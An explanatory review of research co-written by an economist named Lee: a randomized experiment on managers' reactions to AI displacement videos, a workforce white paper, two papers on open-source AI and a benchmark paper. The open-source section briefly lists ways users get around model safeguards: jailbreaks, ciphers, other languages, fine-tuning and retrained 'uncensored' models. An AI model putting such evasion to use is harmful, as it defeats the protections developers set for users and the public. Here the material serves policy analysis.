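After the managers answered questions about themselves and their teams, the survey software randomly assigned each of them one of three videos, all about two minutes long and read by the same narrator. Forty percent saw a control video with neutral facts about AI companies, 30 percent saw a summary of research on how AI raises productivity, and 30 percent saw one on how it may displace workers. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are effects of the videos. The Korean survey lacks this kind of causal evidence.

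Merritt and colleagues combined the answers into four indices. The effects are in standard deviations, relative to the control group.

| Index | What managers were asked | Displacement video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Plans to start, expand, slow or stop using AI in the team | −0.40 | No significant effect |
| AI advocacy | Willingness to argue for more or less AI in the organization | −0.44 | No clear effect |
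| Staffing intentions | Expected change in headcount over the next year | −0.2 | No significant effect |
| Staffing advocacy | Willingness to argue for hiring or for layoffs | About 0 | No significant effect |

About two in three managers who saw the displacement video scored below the control group's average on AI adoption and advocacy, and 58 percent did on staffing intentions, compared with half of the control group. These effects are large for a two-minute video, and similar experiments on climate policy, immigration and redistribution have moved opinions much less. The staffing effect came mostly from American managers, although the gap between the countries is not significant after controlling for managers' circumstances.

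The productivity video probably had little effect because most managers already believed its message. It raised advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations where teams rarely used AI, but had no effect where they used it often.

The video about AI displacing workers made managers want both less AI and fewer staff. If they saw AI mainly as a replacement for people, they should have wanted more AI. To find out why they didn't, Merritt and colleagues measured how each video changed beliefs about AI's benefits and risks, then multiplied each change by the strength of the link between that belief and each outcome. Lower perceived benefits account for nearly 40 percent of the fall in AI adoption plans, and higher perceived risks for another 30 percent. These shares are rough because, although the change in beliefs comes from random assignment, the link between beliefs and plans is only a correlation.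 The same two beliefs account for less than a quarter of the fall in staffing intentions. The researchers suspect that the video left managers more uncertain in general.

A simpler possibility is that some managers were predicting cuts that other people would make, since the staffing question asked what change in headcount they expected. That would explain why their willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs did not change. If so, the video made managers more pessimistic about staffing without making them want fewer employees.

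These outcomes are all intentions that managers stated minutes after watching a video. Nobody has checked whether they went on to buy less software or hire fewer people. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Prolific's users are more comfortable with technology than most people, so a sample with more skeptics might respond more to good news. Outside the experiment, managers hear about AI all the time from employers, colleagues and the press, so the effect of one video could fade quickly.

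Lee had worked on a similar experiment before ChatGPT was released. In a study published in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2022, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Benjamin Larsen, Lee and Michael Webb gave American managers information about possible AI regulation. The information made the managers attach more importance to ethical issues but reduced their intent to adopt AI.

The two experiments suggest that a government that announces rules for AI may get more careful adoption but less of it. That can be reasonable, since one purpose of rules is to discourage careless uses. Warnings about displacement also slowed planned adoption, but they didn't make managers more protective of their staff, and they lowered expected headcount. If managers act on these intentions, fear of displacement could reduce hiring before AI takes over any work. That might contribute a little to the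 weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations, although no study has tested the connection. This is no reason for governments to hide forecasts, but they should expect employers to react to them. Campaigns that promote AI's productivity benefits would have little effect on managers who already use it and more effect on teams that don't.

### The 2025 white paper on workforce policy

The white paper grew out of a workshop that Notre Dame held in Washington in March 2025. It came out that September with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. It has 17 authors from universities, research institutes, companies and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Lee led the project and helped write the summary, the sections on AI's abilities and labor market effects, and the conclusion. Others, including Harry Holzer of Georgetown University and Michael Horrigan of the Upjohn Institute,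 wrote the policy sections, so the recommendations are not Lee's alone.

The most practical recommendations concern data. The US government updates its lists of occupations and tasks only about every eight to ten years. Lee and colleagues want it to collect job titles electronically and have software sort them into occupations, which would reveal new kinds of jobs sooner. They would add questions about AI to surveys of individual workplaces and questions about tasks to the Current Population Survey. They would also require states to record occupations alongside the wages that employers report for unemployment insurance, as Washington State already does with hours worked. These measures would mostly build on existing systems and would supply much of the data on adoption that the studies of AI exposure lack.

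For education and training, the white paper recommends teaching students both how to use AI and skills such as critical thinking, and extending federal grants to more short courses. It also proposes digital "skill wallets" that hold a worker's credentials and subsidized accounts to pay for training throughout a career. The white paper concedes that most of these ideas have not been rigorously evaluated and recommends testing them before expanding them.

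The evidence for sectoral training is stronger. In these programs, an organization that knows an industry brings employers together with trainers, who prepare people for jobs those employers need to fill. The best programs have produced large and lasting earnings gains for disadvantaged workers, but they are expensive and hard to expand. Community colleges that attempt something similar have had mixed results.

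In its advice on training, the white paper suggests that presenting AI as "augmented intelligence" could greatly increase workers' openness to it. This fits poorly with the managers experiment, in which good news about AI had little effect except in teams that rarely used it. Workers may respond differently, and the white paper also advises employers to discuss the risks openly, but better branding alone seems unlikely to achieve much.

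The authors are more cautious about policies for particular regions. They suggest the federal Tech Hubs program, which funds regional technology clusters, as a possible model, but admit that the evidence on regional policy is mixed and that subsidies based only on a business's location are hard to justify.

The authors do not agree on a single plan for the safety net. They set out three approaches for lawmakers with different politics: wait for clearer signs of disruption, expand programs in advance, or write automatic triggers into law that expand benefits when conditions worsen and shrink them when conditions improve. If many people were losing jobs and there were few openings, a trigger could make unemployment benefits last longer. If many people were losing jobs but openings were plentiful, it could raise payments without extending them, so that people still had a reason to look for work.

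Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job, has some of the strongest supporting evidence. A US program for older workers who had lost jobs to imports raised their employment and their earnings over time. Workers who received training through the same wider program earned more than comparable workers for roughly a decade. These results concern trade and may not carry over to AI if it keeps changing which skills employers want. Subsidized jobs raise employment in the short term, but the gains tend to fade when the subsidy ends. The authors support studying a universal basic income but advise against adding one to existing programs because of the cost.

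The white paper also proposes higher unemployment taxes on employers that lay people off permanently, to discourage them from replacing workers with machines. This tax and the triggers are designed for a wave of layoffs, but the later evidence on young workers points to slower hiring. In that case, a trigger tied to the unemployment rate might never take effect, and a firm that stopped hiring would owe no extra tax. People looking for their first job generally can't claim unemployment insurance either, because eligibility depends on past earnings. A trigger that tracked hiring by age and occupation would suit this problem better, but would need the improved data the white paper recommends.

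## Position papers on open-source generative AI and on benchmarks

Lee also co-wrote two 2024 papers that argue for open-source generative AI. Much of the debate concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it. The public can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, even if the developer withholds the training data or code. Both papers generally use "open source" for models whose training data and code are public too.

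*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper presented at ICML, has 24 authors and deals with AI roughly as it was in 2024. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a longer report with 25 authors, extends the case to far more capable systems. Francisco Eiras and Aleksandar Petrov, both of Oxford, come first on both author lists, and Lee is next to last. The longer report has a disclaimer that not every author agrees with every view in it, so co-authorship is not enough to attribute any single argument to Lee.

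### Rating how open a model is

Developers often release some parts of a model and keep others private, so Eiras and colleagues rate 12 components separately. These include the code and data for three stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of high-quality examples. In alignment, developers adjust it to human preferences. The other components are the code and data for testing the model, the code for running it, and the weights.

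Each component gets a rating from 1 (not released in any form) to 5 (public without restrictions). The levels in between depend mostly on the license, which gets one point for each of five permissions: research use, commercial use, free modification, copyrighting derived work, and sharing that work under another license. Four points put a component at level 4, and two or three put it at level 3. A model's weights are at level 2 if people can use the model only by paying for access over the internet.

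For example, the license for Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, allows research, commercial use (up to 700 million monthly users) and copyright in derived work, but not free modification or a different license. These three permissions earn three points, so the weights and the code for running the model are at level 3. Meta released none of the other eight components that applied to Llama 2.

| Component | Llama 2 (Meta) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pythia (EleutherAI) |
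|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training code | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning code | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Alignment code | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Pre-training data | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| Alignment data | 1 | 1 | n/a |
| General evaluation code | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Automatic safety evaluation code | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Data for performance tests | n/a | 1 | n/a |
| Data for safety tests | 1 | 1 | n/a |
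| Code for running the model | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Architecture and weights | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The ratings are more useful one by one than as a total, because the weights matter more than any other component for what users can do with a model, good or bad. People can download and change Llama 2 but not GPT-4, yet by a simple count the two are almost equally closed, with 8 of 10 components at the lowest level for Llama 2 and 9 of 11 for GPT-4.

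Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 40 influential language models from 2019 to 2023. According to their ratings, the public could download the weights of 23. Training data and safety tests were much less open. Developers had published the fine-tuning data for only 1 of the 14 models that had such data to rate, and the safety test data for only 4 of 13.

The longer report covers 45 models, up to April 2024, and adds that the most open ones performed worst. Its examples, Pythia and Google's T5, are small, and T5 dates from 2019, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness itself. Ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, suggest that the gap between GPT-4 and the best open-weight models was closing. In the December 2023 figures, GPT-4 led Llama 2, the best open-weight model on the list, by 166 points, so voters would prefer GPT-4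 about 72 percent of the time. By May 2024, its lead over Llama 3 was 49 points, which lowers that rate to about 57 percent.

### The case for open release

Both papers divide AI development into three stages, based on adoption and technical progress instead of dates:

- **Near term:** people explore and experiment with existing technology.
- **Mid term:** use becomes widespread and developers scale up the same technology, but its abilities do not radically improve.
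- **Long term:** a technical advance makes AI dramatically more capable.

The ICML paper defends open release only in the near and mid term. It first argues that people can do things with an open model that they can't do with a closed one. Researchers can examine how it works, repeat each other's experiments and study its failures. Open models helped them develop direct preference optimization, a way to train a model on human preferences that takes less computation. A hospital or bank can keep more control over its data, and no supplier can withdraw the model it depends on. People can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, as developers did for Basque with Latxa. Sharing weights also saves the energy others would use to train similar models.

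The claim that open models save money is weaker. The models may be free to download, but a firm still has to pay for staff, computing and security, so large companies save the most. These costs are complementary investments, like the databases and cloud computing in the Korean study.

A bigger problem is that many of the benefits require training data and code, which developers rarely release. A company that publishes only the weights creates most of the misuse risk but provides only some of the benefits.

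The longer report lists a dozen advantages of open release in the near to mid term and two disadvantages: people can make an open model produce unsafe content, and its developer can't recall or update it. These counts mean little, since one serious harm could outweigh many conveniences. The size of the marginal risk, meaning the extra danger of releasing a model openly instead of keeping it closed, matters more.

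Eiras and colleagues think this risk is small because closed models also fail. Users get around their safeguards by using jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), writing in a cipher or another language, or fine-tuning the models through services that companies sell. Closed models can also leak, as one from the French company Mistral did through an early customer. Rules for large companies don't stop criminals from building their own models. For nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the hard part is obtaining materials, equipment and practical skill, and an open model makes that no easier than a closed one does.

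### Why release is hard to undo

The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the company can usually fix it or cut off access. But copies of an open model stay in circulation, and malicious users will ignore any change to the license. Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that nobody can monitor or moderate how people use these models. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts "uncensored" versions that people have retrained to follow any instruction.

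Eiras and colleagues accept that open models have these weaknesses and that several studies found closed models safer. They reply that closed safeguards fail too, that a company can't always withdraw a closed model running on a customer's own machines, and that developers and hosting sites can adopt careful release policies. Closed models are imperfect, but being able to block a user or fix a fault after release is still a real advantage.

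The longer report adds that attackers may lose interest in older models as better closed models appear, which are more closely monitored. But monitoring gives attackers a reason to avoid closed models. The argument also works only if open models stay well behind, whereas the ICML paper predicts that the gap will narrow and counts that as a benefit.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and trail the strongest closed models by some months. The lag gives defenders a little time to prepare, but open models are still useful to attackers.

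The argument about cybersecurity has aged worst. Eiras and colleagues wrote that advanced open models add little risk because AI generalizes poorly beyond its training data, and that they knew of no evidence that it could discover unknown software flaws. They accepted that progress in generative AI could change this. Models have since become much better at tests of hacking ability. The 2024 argument is therefore no longer enough to show that the added risk is small, although test scores don't measure real attacks and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

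Developers could make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This is probably a stronger safeguard than teaching the model to refuse requests, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to train it back in. The ICML paper suggests that greater openness about data could help developers build models that are "pre-trained for safety rather than aligned post-hoc", but calls for more research.

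The argument about physical obstacles is stronger for biological weapons, but Eiras and colleagues still make an exception for specialized biological design tools, whose developers they ask to limit access where possible. As general models get better at biology, it becomes harder to justify leaving them out of this exception.

### The long term and existential risk

The longer report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive or information tasks, and calls discussion of its risks highly speculative. The strongest models of late 2026 arguably meet this definition, but developers built them largely by extending existing methods, an approach the papers associate with the mid term. No measurable boundary separates the stages, so it is unclear whether the ICML paper's argument still applies to the newest models.

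Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. Eiras and colleagues think this risk gets too much attention, but they argue that open release would reduce it. With open models, more scientists could work on technical alignment, which the paper defines as making AI behave according to the intentions, values and safety requirements of its creators and providers. An open community might also notice failures earlier, and outsiders could use open systems to monitor closed ones. If AGI arrives before technical alignment, they expect the choice between open and closed to matter much less, because nobody could contain an uncontrollable system.

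If technical alignment succeeds, the paper's main concern is who controls the system. It argues that a closed AGI would give one company or government unprecedented power, whereas open release would let regulators, companies and consumers keep each other in check. This is a reasonable concern, but a balance of power protects people only if defending against an attack is about as easy as carrying one out. If a small group could use an aligned system to design and release a pathogen, giving everyone else the same system might not help much. The paper responds that governments and criminals can misuse closed systems too, which is true but doesn't show that the danger would be equal. Open weights also wouldn't make everyone equally powerful, since very large models need a lot of computing power.

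The longer report is cautious about jobs, the subject closest to Lee's own research. Open models might support a more competitive market that creates new kinds of work, but Eiras and colleagues call this argument speculative and treat mass unemployment as a risk of both open and closed AI.

### Policy recommendations

The two papers do not propose forcing companies to release their models. The longer report makes these policy recommendations:

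- Regulate the improper use of generative AI models.
- Do not restrict open-source development. Developers should not be liable for improper or illegal use of their models, provided that the models as developed do not encourage it.
- Make an exception for developers who obtain training data or produce models "reasonably known or suspected to be illegal" at the time of development.
- Create comprehensive ways to support people and communities that generative AI harms.
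- Keep best practices for open-source developers voluntary.

It asks developers to follow four of these practices where practical, relevant and proportional:

1. **Pre-development engagement:** consult the people a model may affect, and consider whether to build or release it at all.
2. **Training transparency:** publish the training and evaluation data, the code, intermediate versions of the model and training logs.
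3. **Safety evaluations:** follow current best practice, including automated and manual tests, and publish the tests.
4. **Documentation:** explain how the model was built and tested, what it is for and how well it should perform, and consider a license that bars certain uses.

The ICML paper has a slightly different list of five priorities for developers: improve the transparency and provenance of data, improve open evaluation and benchmarking, conduct security audits at several levels, compare open models with closed ones, and study their broader effects on society.

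The wording on regulation softened before the conference. The abstract of the April 2024 preprint mentioned calls for tighter rules, followed by the warning, "This regulation is likely to put at risk the budding field." In the abstract in the conference proceedings, regulation "is important" but must not put the field at risk. The longer report kept the preprint's warning, which fits its opposition to regulating open-source development.

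The recommendation on liability is the most debatable. Rules against improper use work only if the authorities can identify the user, which is harder when people run models privately. The developer may also be the only party able to test for a danger before release. Eiras and colleagues reply that developers can't foresee every use and that legal uncertainty could suppress a fragile field. In the earlier experiment, information about regulation reduced managers' intent to adopt AI, which gives the concern about legal uncertainty some indirect support, though the experiment did not study developers.

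The European Union's AI Act mainly requires transparency from providers of open-source general-purpose models, but it can impose further obligations if a model poses "systemic risk". This approach seems better suited to models that are good at hacking than a rule that leaves all safety testing voluntary.

### The 2026 paper on benchmarks

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), an ICML paper by Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and ten co-authors, including Lee, argues that AI research relies too heavily on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. When benchmark scores decide which research continues, the field can drop ideas whose value appears only later. Neural networks, for instance, lost ground to another method around 2000, before more data and better hardware made them the basis of modern AI.

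Lotfi and colleagues think this matters more for alignment and safety. A test can check whether a photograph contains a bird, but people disagree about what makes a system aligned or safe, so a higher score may not mean progress. They would keep benchmarks but judge papers by several sets of criteria, protect venues for work that is hard to compare, fund research over longer periods, and train researchers to question the tests.

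One objection is that the claim can't be disproved, because nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. The authors concede they can't identify specific losses, but compare their case to protecting species before anyone knows which will prove essential. They also cite evidence that AI research has become narrower, though they accept that computing costs and industry influence contribute to this.
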